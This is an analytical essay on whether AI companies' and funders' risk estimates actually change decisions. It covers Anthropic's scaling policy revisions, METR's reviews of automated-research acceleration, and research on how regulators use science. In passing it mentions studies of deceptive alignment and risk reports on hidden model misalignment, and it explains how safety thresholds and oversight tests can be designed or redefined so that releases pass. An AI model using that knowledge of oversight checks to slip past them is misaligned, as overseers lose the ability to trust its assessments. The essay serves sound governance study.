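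Some of the sharpest objections to p(doom) come from people who rate the risk high. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave separate estimates for different outcomes. He put the chance that AI systems take over at 22 percent, and the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20 percent, with 11 of those 20 points due to a takeover. He gave a 46 percent chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in that same period. Anyone could honestly report 11, 20, 22 or 46 percent as Christiano's p(doom). He also warned that his numbers changed from day to day, usually without any new evidence. An official using these estimates would first have to decide which outcome the policy was meant to prevent.

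### A funder that named its thresholds

The Future Fund was a charitable fund that gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and AI was one of its top priorities. In September 2022 its head, Nick Beckstead, published his own probabilities on three questions and offered $500,000 for any analysis that moved one of them to a stated threshold.

| Question | Beckstead's estimate | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
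|---|---|---|---|
| If artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070, will loss of control cause an existential catastrophe? | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| Will AGI arrive by 2043? | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| Will AGI arrive by 2100? | 60% | 30% | None |

The prize rose to $1.5 million for moving either of the first two estimates below 3 percent or above 75 percent. Beckstead wrote that the fund might be wrong to worry about AI, or not worried enough, and that finding out would change how it allocated "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)". The prizes were small compared with that spending. If the fund was going to spend $300 million on AI and there was a 2 percent chance that an essay would show the money would be wasted, the expected value of finding out was $6 million, four times the largest prize.

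Under these thresholds, persuading Beckstead that the risk was 10 percent, or 30 percent, would not have won the $500,000 prize. He thought only larger changes would clearly affect the fund's work, so most arguments about p(doom) would have mattered little to this funder.

At 7 percent or 35 percent the fund would rethink its spending, but Beckstead didn't say how the spending would change. The fund itself judged whether it had been persuaded. As a check, it offered to pay at least $200,000 if an outside panel of superforecasters thought it had wrongly refused one of the large prizes.

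Commenters on the announcement found other weaknesses. One pointed out that academic reviewers had already criticised reports the fund relied on, apparently without much effect, and that experts would want to know why before they spent months on an entry. Another replied that those reviews were more favourable than the quotations suggested. A third objected that the rules excluded some of the best arguments against funding AI safety, such as the argument that the risk is high but money can't reduce it. None of the fund's three questions was about how much risk a grant would remove.

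FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022 and the fund's staff resigned, so nobody found out whether the fund would have kept its promise. Beckstead added a note that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

Open Philanthropy, a larger foundation that also funded AI safety, adopted the idea. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, asked for essays on the first two questions and offered $225,000 in prizes, but gave no thresholds. The contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, lists six winners, including *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* and *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Most of the six argued that some part of the danger was smaller than people feared.

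The foundation gave a separate $75,000 to the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and called their results the best recent challenge to its view of AI. The tournament's median estimates of the chance of extinction if AGI arrives by 2070 were 1 percent among superforecasters and 6 percent among experts. Taken at face value, both are below Beckstead's 7 percent threshold, and the lower one would have earned $1.5 million. The comparison isn't exact, because Beckstead also counted catastrophes that people survive.

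Paying critics is better evidence of an open mind than just inviting them, but Schukraft doesn't name any probability or grant that the winning essays changed. Open Philanthropy kept funding AI safety on a large scale, without its staff agreeing on the risk. A commenter in the forum thread *Question just to double-check* had surveyed four of them on the chance that AI would drastically reduce the value of the future, and they answered 50, 50, 35 and 6 percent.

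## Do AI companies' risk assessments change what the companies do?

The Future Fund collapsed before anyone could see whether a new estimate would change its spending. The leading AI companies have made similar promises about their models, and there is now a record of what they did. In a *safety framework*, a company publishes which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. In a *risk report*, it assesses how dangerous its models are with its safeguards in place. The companies write the frameworks, run most of the tests and judge the results themselves, and a bad result can prevent a product launch.

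### From a test to a grade to an action

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Its testers ask technical questions of a version of the model that doesn't refuse them, and they may also compare how far novices get in planning an attack with and without the model. Specialists then grade the model by comparing the results with a threshold. The company described that threshold in advance, along with the safeguards or reviews that should follow from the grade.

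Most of the thresholds are descriptions rather than numbers. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one threshold covers AI that can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use biological or chemical weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic promises AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for models that cross this threshold. These include filters that block dangerous answers, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and extra security against model theft.

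The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main grades for models. A model rates "High" if it could make an existing route to severe harm easier and "Critical" if it could open a new one. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a High model and during development for a Critical one. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels", and the company runs tests meant to flag a model before it reaches one. If a model does reach one, the company must make a case that the model is safe before releasing it.

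Executives make most of the decisions about how to act on risk assessments. At Anthropic, staff experts draft a risk report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, receive the report afterward. They have to approve it only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI poses the danger anyway.

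Other people at Anthropic can object to a decision. The trust can demand an outside review, at least 200 employees see the full report, and any employee can report a suspected breach anonymously. At OpenAI, an internal safety group advises senior leaders, who make the decision, and the board can overrule them. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to an internal governance body.

### What the law adds

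California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a summary of their risk assessment when they release a new frontier model. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

The European Union published a code of practice in July 2025 to help companies comply with its AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send their safety framework, and a report on each of their most capable models, to the European Commission's AI Office. They have to publish only summaries, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce risk.

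Neither California nor the EU sets a maximum acceptable risk, so each company chooses its own. California can punish a company for breaking a promise, but not for making a weak one. Anthropic also writes separate documents to comply with laws such as California's SB 53, so breaking a promise in its better-known policy would not necessarily be illegal.

### Releases that changed

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. The company explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not established that the model was over the weapons threshold, but could no longer rule it out. It released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, the same day under the older, looser standard. This is good evidence that the assessment affected the company's decision, because it faced the same commercial pressures with both models but treated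 them differently.

Eight days before the launch, however, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded theft by the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state, and it now excluded theft by all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that amateurs are more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a model than by stealing one. That is plausible, but if Anthropic could not have met the wider standard by 22 May, the change allowed it to launch on time without breaking its policy.

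OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the agent as having High capability in biology and turned on the matching safeguards, although it had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

In those cases the assessment changed the safeguards, but the products still came out. In April 2026 Anthropic went further and withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations to find and fix flaws in their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. In June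 Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, so it didn't require this restriction. That same month, the company had added a reminder to the policy that it was free to pause development or release even where the policy didn't call for it. Anthropic therefore made the most costly of these decisions at its own discretion, and it could have lifted the restriction the same way.

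OpenAI's first "Critical" ratings, given to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra for cybersecurity, are harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) supports the ratings. The institute switched off the models' safeguards and tested them on its hardest simulated company network. Both broke in on every completed run without human help, although nobody was defending the network and a setup error had given the models extra access.

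The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had worked out adequate safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra's Critical grade did not prevent its general release. If the grade had any effect, it was on the safeguards, which would have to be stricter than those for a High model. The institute tested the model without safeguards, so its results can't show whether they are stricter.

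### Thresholds that moved

Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its policy, so outsiders can see which promises it revised and when.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | An AI's ability to copy itself and survive on its own now leads to more testing, and no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically |
| May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard excludes all sophisticated insiders |
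| February 2026 | The strictest safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry |
| April 2026 | The threshold for automated research refers to faster AI progress, not to more productive researchers |
| July 2026 | AI progress at a constant or slowing pace does not meet that threshold, even if it would be far slower without AI's help |

The February 2026 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was the largest. Under an earlier version, the company could deploy a model only if the model was well short of the thresholds or had the required safeguards. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do from what the industry should do, and says of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful company paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace.

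Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead in developing AI that can automate research, or if every competitor with such AI has strong protections and Anthropic doesn't. Otherwise, an unfavorable risk assessment mainly obliges the company to explain itself. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the risk reports as a way for Anthropic to signal that the industry's risk is unacceptably high, even if the company decides to proceed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

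The timing is also a reason for suspicion. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy. The July change took effect on 8 July, one week before the company assessed its models for its next risk report.

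There are good reasons for some of the revisions. Suppose AI tools double the speed of research, but other sources of progress slow down, so models improve at the same pace as last year. Anthropic wants the threshold to identify self-reinforcing, accelerating progress, and this case doesn't qualify. People also often discover that a definition is ambiguous only when they have to apply it. But in both the April and July revisions, Anthropic itself resolved an ambiguity by choosing the reading that was harder to meet.

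### A factor of 1.97

Anthropic treats automated AI research as a threshold because it could make every other danger arrive sooner. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its researchers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. At double speed, one year brings two years of progress, so if effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

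In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as "very low". METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed that part of the report and thought the evidence didn't support the rating. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the rating on that evidence alone, but accepted it because later tests showed that the model couldn't do such research.

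Anthropic's next report came in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read both versions and calculated from the private figures that the factor was 1.97.

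In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the models posed little risk of catastrophe. But it thought Anthropic had understated the acceleration and had plausibly crossed its threshold by mid-July. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the company hadn't crossed it.

Nobody can measure research speed well enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR also estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 using other reasonable methods. With a range that wide, a company can honestly report a figure above or below 2, and it may prefer the convenient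 one, as JPMorgan did when a new model halved a figure that had breached its limit.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus Anthropic prepared before selling shares to the public. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, it announced that it had met the threshold.

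Anthropic based this decision on the progress it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Its policy allows this, since the company need only "observe or expect" a doubling for the threshold to apply. The rule makes sense because by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. But relying on expectations makes the grade very hard to check. Anthropic had METR withhold the forecasts it had seen, and the prospectus doesn't identify the future models or say how much acceleration the company expects.

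A company that always understated its risk estimates would be unlikely to have volunteered this. But investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus, so Anthropic had a legal reason to disclose it. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

The new grade's effect is less clear. Anthropic's policy calls for ambitious security research, closer monitoring of AI development inside the company, and better methods for finding holes in its filters. Some of this work was already under way. The company had launched the security projects by April, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October it met its goal for finding holes in the filters. Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" after announcing that it had met the threshold.

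On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each one for research on making AI more capable, the activity the threshold concerns.

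The delay came 20 days after the new grade, but the grade may not have caused it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and he had already called in September for the industry to slow down. The same worry could have led to both the grade and the delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read the first version of the prospectus to mean that nothing would make Anthropic slow down alone, and the delay counts against that view.

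An assessment can change a company's decision without making the world much safer. The six-week training delay probably had only a small effect on the danger. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

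### How much risk is acceptable?

Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably be disastrous, reviewed five companies' safety frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (April 2025). They found that no framework stated how much risk the company would accept once its safeguards were in place, or included a plan for estimating that risk. The companies listed dangers they could foresee and guarded against each one, but didn't estimate the total risk, including the risk from dangers they had missed.

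The total risk matters because small risks add up. If ten independent dangers each have a 1 percent chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is almost 10 percent, though a company could call every one of them low. Anthropic had left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because nobody understood the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues replied that a poorly understood danger should still be included, with a wider range for its estimate. They also noted that Anthropic had dropped an early promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

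Collman and colleagues at MIRI suspect that companies avoid numerical risk estimates because honest ones would alarm investors and politicians. That may be true, but MIRI has already decided what an honest estimate would show. Collman and colleagues cite NASA as a mature organisation that publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure, but NASA's managers once put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, which was far too low. Requiring an organisation to publish an estimate doesn't ensure that the estimate is honest, though it does give critics a specific claim to challenge.

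The companies have since addressed some of this criticism. In the same month, OpenAI replaced the framework that Collman and colleagues had reviewed. It defined severe harm in deaths and dollars, but did not specify what probability of that harm would be acceptable. Anthropic now promises to assess overall risk in each report and explain why the benefits justify it. It says that AI is changing too fast to specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model is too dangerous, and that fixed lists of safeguards proved too rigid.

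Even so, the grades are words rather than numbers. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that hidden, severe misalignment throughout a model is "very unlikely", partly because several separate considerations each make it "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". One reader might take "somewhat unlikely" to mean 10 percent and another 40 percent, so both could accept the whole argument and still disagree about the risk by a factor of four or more.

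### Why a strict limit rewards low estimates

A company could instead set a numerical limit on risk and promise to stop whenever its estimate exceeds that limit. Leonie Koessler and two colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI consider this approach in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Setting a limit in advance binds the company, but it also gives the company a stronger reason to produce a low estimate, which is easy to do because AI risk estimates are so uncertain.

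Suppose the limit is 1 percent and an honest estimate, made by multiplying the probabilities of five steps, is 2 percent. Reducing each probability by 13 percent halves the estimate (0.87^5 is about 0.5), which brings it just under the limit. Nobody could show that any one of those reductions was unreasonable.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that regulators check companies' estimates or require more assessors, including outsiders. A company could also have a different person estimate each step. For a biological attack, one assessor would judge how much a model helps with the idea, another how much it helps with obtaining the organism, and so on. None of them could aim for an overall estimate below the limit without knowing the other figures. This wouldn't help if they were all optimistic, since five estimates that were each 13 percent too low would still halve the result.

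Their main advice is that risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates become more reliable. If an estimate is over the limit, the company might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests. They also suggest using risk estimates to set capability thresholds, because companies can test capabilities more reliably than they can estimate risk.

This weakens the incentive to produce a low estimate, because a high one no longer stops a product automatically. Anthropic's present policy works similarly, which may have made the company more willing to announce in November that it had met its threshold. The disadvantage is that executives regain the discretion that a strict limit was supposed to remove. Koessler and colleagues also warn that if companies measure only the risk they add to what their rivals create, each may behave recklessly because it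 expects the others to. When Anthropic relies heavily on that kind of argument, its board and trust must approve the report.

### What outside assessors can see and publish

METR gained much more access to Anthropic during 2026. For an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 published on 1 September, METR (2026) worked mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR could also test the model itself for 10 working days, and Anthropic could edit the summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the private version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it removed nothing.

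The study of research speed was far more thorough. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw data on unreleased models, computing power, staff numbers and how employees used AI. They did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

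METR could publish its main conclusions, but little of what they were based on. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say that evidence was missing and whether a conclusion depended on it, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

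Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. But he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. If METR is right that AI research is accelerating dangerously, the risk of helping other companies go faster is a serious reason for secrecy, though secrecy also suits a company with trade secrets to protect.

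METR's staff disagreed about how to read the evidence. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

In October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like that of employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication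 delays. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, these assessors depend on the companies' permission. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full METR report, which would let elected officials see the evidence that Anthropic removed.

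## How can justification be told apart from real use?

A company's private documents help an outside assessor only if the assessor knows what to look for. A company that acts on its risk estimates and a company that merely cites them can publish the same report and release the same model. Decision theory has an exact test for the difference, but it requires information that outsiders rarely have. Social scientists have developed rougher tests based on interviews, publicity and the dates on documents.

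### What a study is worth

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a model. It gains $1 billion if it releases the model and all goes well, loses $99 billion if the model causes a catastrophe, and gets nothing if it holds the model back. If the probability of catastrophe is p, release is worth on average (1 − p) × 1 − p × 99 = 1 − 100p billion dollars. That is zero when p is 1 percent, so the company should release the model if the risk is lower and hold it back if higher.

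Suppose the company can commission a study before it decides, and everyone knows the study will put the risk at either 0.1 percent or 0.5 percent. Release is worth $0.9 billion in the first case and $0.5 billion in the second, so the company will release the model whatever the study finds. Even if the science is excellent, the study has no value for this decision, and if the company pays for it anyway, it wants the study for some other purpose.

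Now suppose the study is equally likely to return 0.5 percent or 3 percent. Without it, the company has to act on the average, 1.75 percent. Releasing the model would then lose $0.75 billion on average, so the company holds it back and gains nothing. With the study, the company releases the model if the result is 0.5 percent, for an average gain of $0.5 billion, and holds it back if the result is 3 percent, for no gain. Because the two results are equally likely, the company gains $0.25 billion on average with the study. This is the *value of information*, the most the company should pay for the study.

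If both studies returned 0.5 percent, the two companies would publish the same number and release the same model, but only the second would have learned something that affected its choice. An outsider has to know what other results each study could have produced to tell the companies apart.

The value of a study also depends on whose losses count. Suppose the company would go bankrupt after losing $9 billion, and the public would bear the other $90 billion. Release is then worth 1 − 10p billion dollars to shareholders, so the company's break-even risk is 10 percent. A study that can return only 0.5 or 3 percent is worthless to shareholders, because the company would release either way, but it is worth $0.25 billion to a regulator who counts everybody's losses. The executives could commission the study purely to reassure people, and the regulator could still use it to decide whether to intervene.

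Outsiders seldom know what a company stands to lose or what it expected a study to find, but they can ask what result would have changed the plan. Nick Beckstead of the Future Fund answered that question before anyone had entered the fund's contest. An answer given after the result is known is much less informative, because by then anyone can easily name a figure that the study didn't reach.

### An inquiry designed to convince

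An estimate seems to inform a decision if the decision changes when the estimate does, but somebody may have designed the inquiry to produce a particular decision. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted, guilty or not. The judge wants to get each case right, and so convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but has to report the full result honestly.

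With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30 defendants in 100. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate test that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Someone it incriminates is then 50 percent likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge convicts all 60, despite knowing exactly how the prosecutor designed the test.

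The judge's decision depends on the result in every case, yet the value of the information to the judge is zero. A judge who acquits everyone is right about the 70 innocent defendants. With the prosecutor's test, the judge correctly convicts the 30 guilty people and correctly acquits 40 of the innocent ones, which is also 70 correct decisions.

The same thing can happen to the $0.25 billion study. Suppose a company's staff choose the safety test and its board decides on release, taking everyone's losses into account. Half of the models they might build carry a risk of 0.5 percent and half carry a risk of 3 percent. An accurate test would pass only the safer half. The staff instead choose a weaker test that passes all of the safer models and a quarter of the riskier ones. Out of 1,000 models, 500 safer ones and 125 riskier ones pass, with an average risk of exactly 1 percent. The board can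 therefore approve 62.5 percent of models instead of 50 percent, and the $0.25 billion that an accurate test was worth is lost even though nobody has reported a false number.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a person seeking approval benefits from designing the inquiry when the decision-maker would otherwise refuse and a slight change of opinion wouldn't alter that refusal. A fixed threshold creates both conditions for any project that doesn't initially meet it. If the punishment in their courtroom example instead rose in proportion to the probability of guilt, no honest investigation could raise the average punishment. The judge's estimates of guilt would still have to average 30 percent, the initial probability, however the prosecutor designed the test.

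An inquiry designed this way produces a recognisable pattern of results. Everyone the prosecutor's test clears is certainly innocent, while the evidence against those it incriminates is only just strong enough to convict. So if a company's approved models kept landing just under its risk limit and its rejected models were far above it, someone should examine how the company chose its tests. A single estimate near the limit is weak evidence of such a design, since an honestly made estimate can also fall there.

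The prosecutor in the example is more constrained than most companies, which can run several tests and choose which to mention after seeing the results. But a real board, unlike the judge, can refuse to decide until somebody runs a better test. Anyone judging whether an estimate informed a decision therefore needs to know who chose the method and whether the people deciding could have insisted on another.

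### Boswell's indicators

Boswell looks for signs in how an organisation sets up and handles its research. One sign is how well the research fits the organisation's task. Officials who want to improve their results will commission work on the things they are trying to improve. Those who mainly want to look competent will copy whatever research arrangements their peers respect, and will care less about the topics. Those who want evidence to use against opponents will choose the topics they are arguing about.

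Another sign is how much decision-makers care about the details. Those who need an answer will read the findings closely and have a way to get them to the staff who write policy. Senior officials looking for support will help choose the topic and quote the conclusions, but take little interest in the methods. Officials who want to look competent may have little contact with the researchers.

The third indicator is publicity. Someone who uses research to make a better decision has no particular reason to advertise it. An organisation that wants credit for having research will publicise that it has it, and one that wants to win an argument will publicise the findings that support its position.

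Publicity was the easiest of these to see in the European Migration Network's case. The Commission paid for what one official called "nice shiny looking brochures" and sent large numbers of them, with letters from the director-general, to members of the European Parliament, governments and campaign groups. Negotiations over the network's legal basis were due in 2007, and officials saw a conference planned for that year as a chance to "sell" the network. An official in the directorate that ran it told Boswell that research institutes' studies and conferences were better ways to learn than the network.

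Boswell concludes that policy-makers advertise research most when its value is symbolic, and that they may be reluctant to credit work that changed their minds. Counting how often a company mentions its risk assessments would therefore be a poor way to find the ones that influenced its decisions, which might be in a private memo. A lack of mentions doesn't prove influence either, because companies also don't mention research they ignored.

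Fit is probably the most useful of the three indicators for AI companies, because outsiders can check what an assessment covers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that Anthropic's February risk report made claims only about Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. The report therefore did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic can't have relied on the report's conclusions when it decided in April to withhold that model from general release.

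### What researchers found in regulators

Symbolic use was likely in Boswell's case. Other researchers have looked for similar signs in regulators, and several have found more instrumental use. In *The Usage of Scientific Knowledge by Independent Regulatory Agencies*, Schrefler (2010) explains that a regulator may use knowledge to learn, to gain legitimacy, or to strengthen its position against the politicians who gave it its powers. In *The role of economic analysis in the decision-making process*, Schrefler (2011) examined three decisions that Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, made between 2005 and 2010. Ofcom mostly used economic analysis to solve the problem at hand, although earlier scholars had called this extremely rare. How a regulator used analysis depended on how much conflict surrounded the decision and how tractable the problem was.

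*The Many Uses of Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Dunlop, Maggetti and colleagues, 2012) compared 31 case studies of the assessments that British and European officials write before they regulate. It sorted the uses into instrumental, political, communicative and perfunctory, and concluded that instrumental use was "not so rare".

Another way to find out is to ask the scientists who give the advice. Rimkutė and Haverland (2015), in *How does the European Commission use scientific expertise?*, wrote to 423 scientists who had sat on the Commission's expert committees, and 120 replied. These were some of their answers about the department they had advised:

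| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| It used science to understand the issues better | 97% | 3% |
| Science was relevant to the proposal it wrote | 90% | 3% |
| It used science to justify choices it had already made | 70% | 16% |
| It had a position and searched for arguments to support it | 44% | 29% |
| It had a clear vision, which the scientists did not change | 35% | 54% |
| It used science for prestige rather than to write the proposal | 18% | 62% |

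If everyone answered both questions, at least 67 percent of the scientists thought the department had used science both to understand the issues and to justify choices it had already made. A test that puts each estimate in only one category would miss this overlap. In *Expertise and regulatory agencies*, Rimkutė (2022) makes the same complaint about the whole field, noting that its categories overlap and its evidence comes mostly from case studies.

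The scientists' 70 percent may be too high, because people tended to agree with the vaguest statement about every kind of use. Rimkutė and Haverland dropped those statements from part of their analysis. The scientists may also have overestimated their own influence. They saw only the early stage, when officials were drafting proposals and few politicians were paying attention. Officials may well have used the same advice differently once they had to defend a proposal in the European Parliament.

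A dispute about bees shows how risk assessment can be used as justification in a capable scientific agency. In April 2012 the European Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to assess the danger to bees from three neonicotinoid pesticides. Campaigners and beekeepers wanted the pesticides banned, and 2.6 million people signed a petition. Academic laboratory studies had found harm, but most of the manufacturers' field studies, in which bees could fly freely, had not. Field studies are more realistic, while laboratory studies are easier to repeat and have more statistical power, so how to weigh them was a real scientific question.

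Rimkutė (2015), in *Explaining Differences in Scientific Expertise Use*, set out in advance how to tell the two uses apart. If EFSA was solving a problem, it would have clear and established rules about which evidence to accept, admit its uncertainty and reach balanced conclusions. If it was supporting a position, the evidence it accepted would favour the people it depended on.

The Commission had told EFSA to take account of new guidance that set stricter standards for field studies. EFSA published its review of the pesticides in January 2013 but didn't finish the guidance until July. Most of the manufacturers' studies followed the old rules and failed the new ones, so EFSA didn't count them. One industry scientist noticed a preference for "data that is substantiating a concern rather than data not supporting the concern". The Commission restricted the pesticides that year, while American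 regulators, who excluded no category of evidence, kept them on the market.

Rimkutė concludes that this was substantiating use, and the timing was decisive. Rimkutė says EFSA's review would have looked like problem-solving if the agency had finished the guidance first and given manufacturers time to meet it. Half of the ten scientists interviewed worked for industry, which had a lot of money at stake, so their accounts may be biased, but the dates come from official documents. The stricter rules may still have been right. An academic scientist argued that bees should have the benefit of the doubt until industry produced better evidence, and a regulator could reasonably agree.

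Choosing the rules of evidence is much like the prosecutor's choice of test. The Commission, which was under pressure to act, had asked for the new standard. EFSA could assess every study honestly under that standard and still reach the conclusion that the standard made likely.

### Five questions for the documents

Researchers can argue indefinitely about what officials really wanted. Documents can settle some narrower questions, which apply equally to alarming and to reassuring estimates.

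**Did somebody commission the estimate before making the decision?** An estimate can't have informed a decision that came first. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Its pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work (Anthropic, 2025) focused on evidence available up to 20 August, when Anthropic completed the main draft. That report can't have informed the release, though other tests did. It could still have informed later releases, since Anthropic meant the conclusion to apply to some future models too (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

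One sign of real use is that decision-makers set the risk threshold before they saw the estimate. Someone who already has the estimate can set the threshold just above it. It also matters whether they kept the threshold unchanged, because people can raise or redefine it when an estimate gets close.

A sign that an estimate is being used as justification is that people look for mistakes only in surprising results they dislike. Records of who reviewed a figure, how long they had and what they asked for can show whether this happened. METR, for example, doubted the staff survey behind a reassuring rating in Anthropic's February report, partly because its own research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. It also thought the argument overlooked the chance that AI would greatly speed up research before being able to fully automate it. METR's verdict stayed the same after it took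 account of the changes Anthropic planned to make.

**Did the summary include the uncertainty?** In the release example, the immediate choice depends only on the average risk, but a company that wants to choose well also needs the range. If the estimate is 0.5 percent and the true risk could easily be 3 percent, it may be worth paying for another study before release. Someone defending a decision already made has no use for the range, and critics could quote it against them.

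One test is whether the decision changed when the estimate was revised. This is the closest thing to an experiment that history offers, because it shows how the same people responded to a different number. The test is most convincing when little else changed at the same time. Britain's climate advisers are a relatively good example because they changed their recommendation only three years after rejecting a tighter target, although protests and politics had also changed by then.

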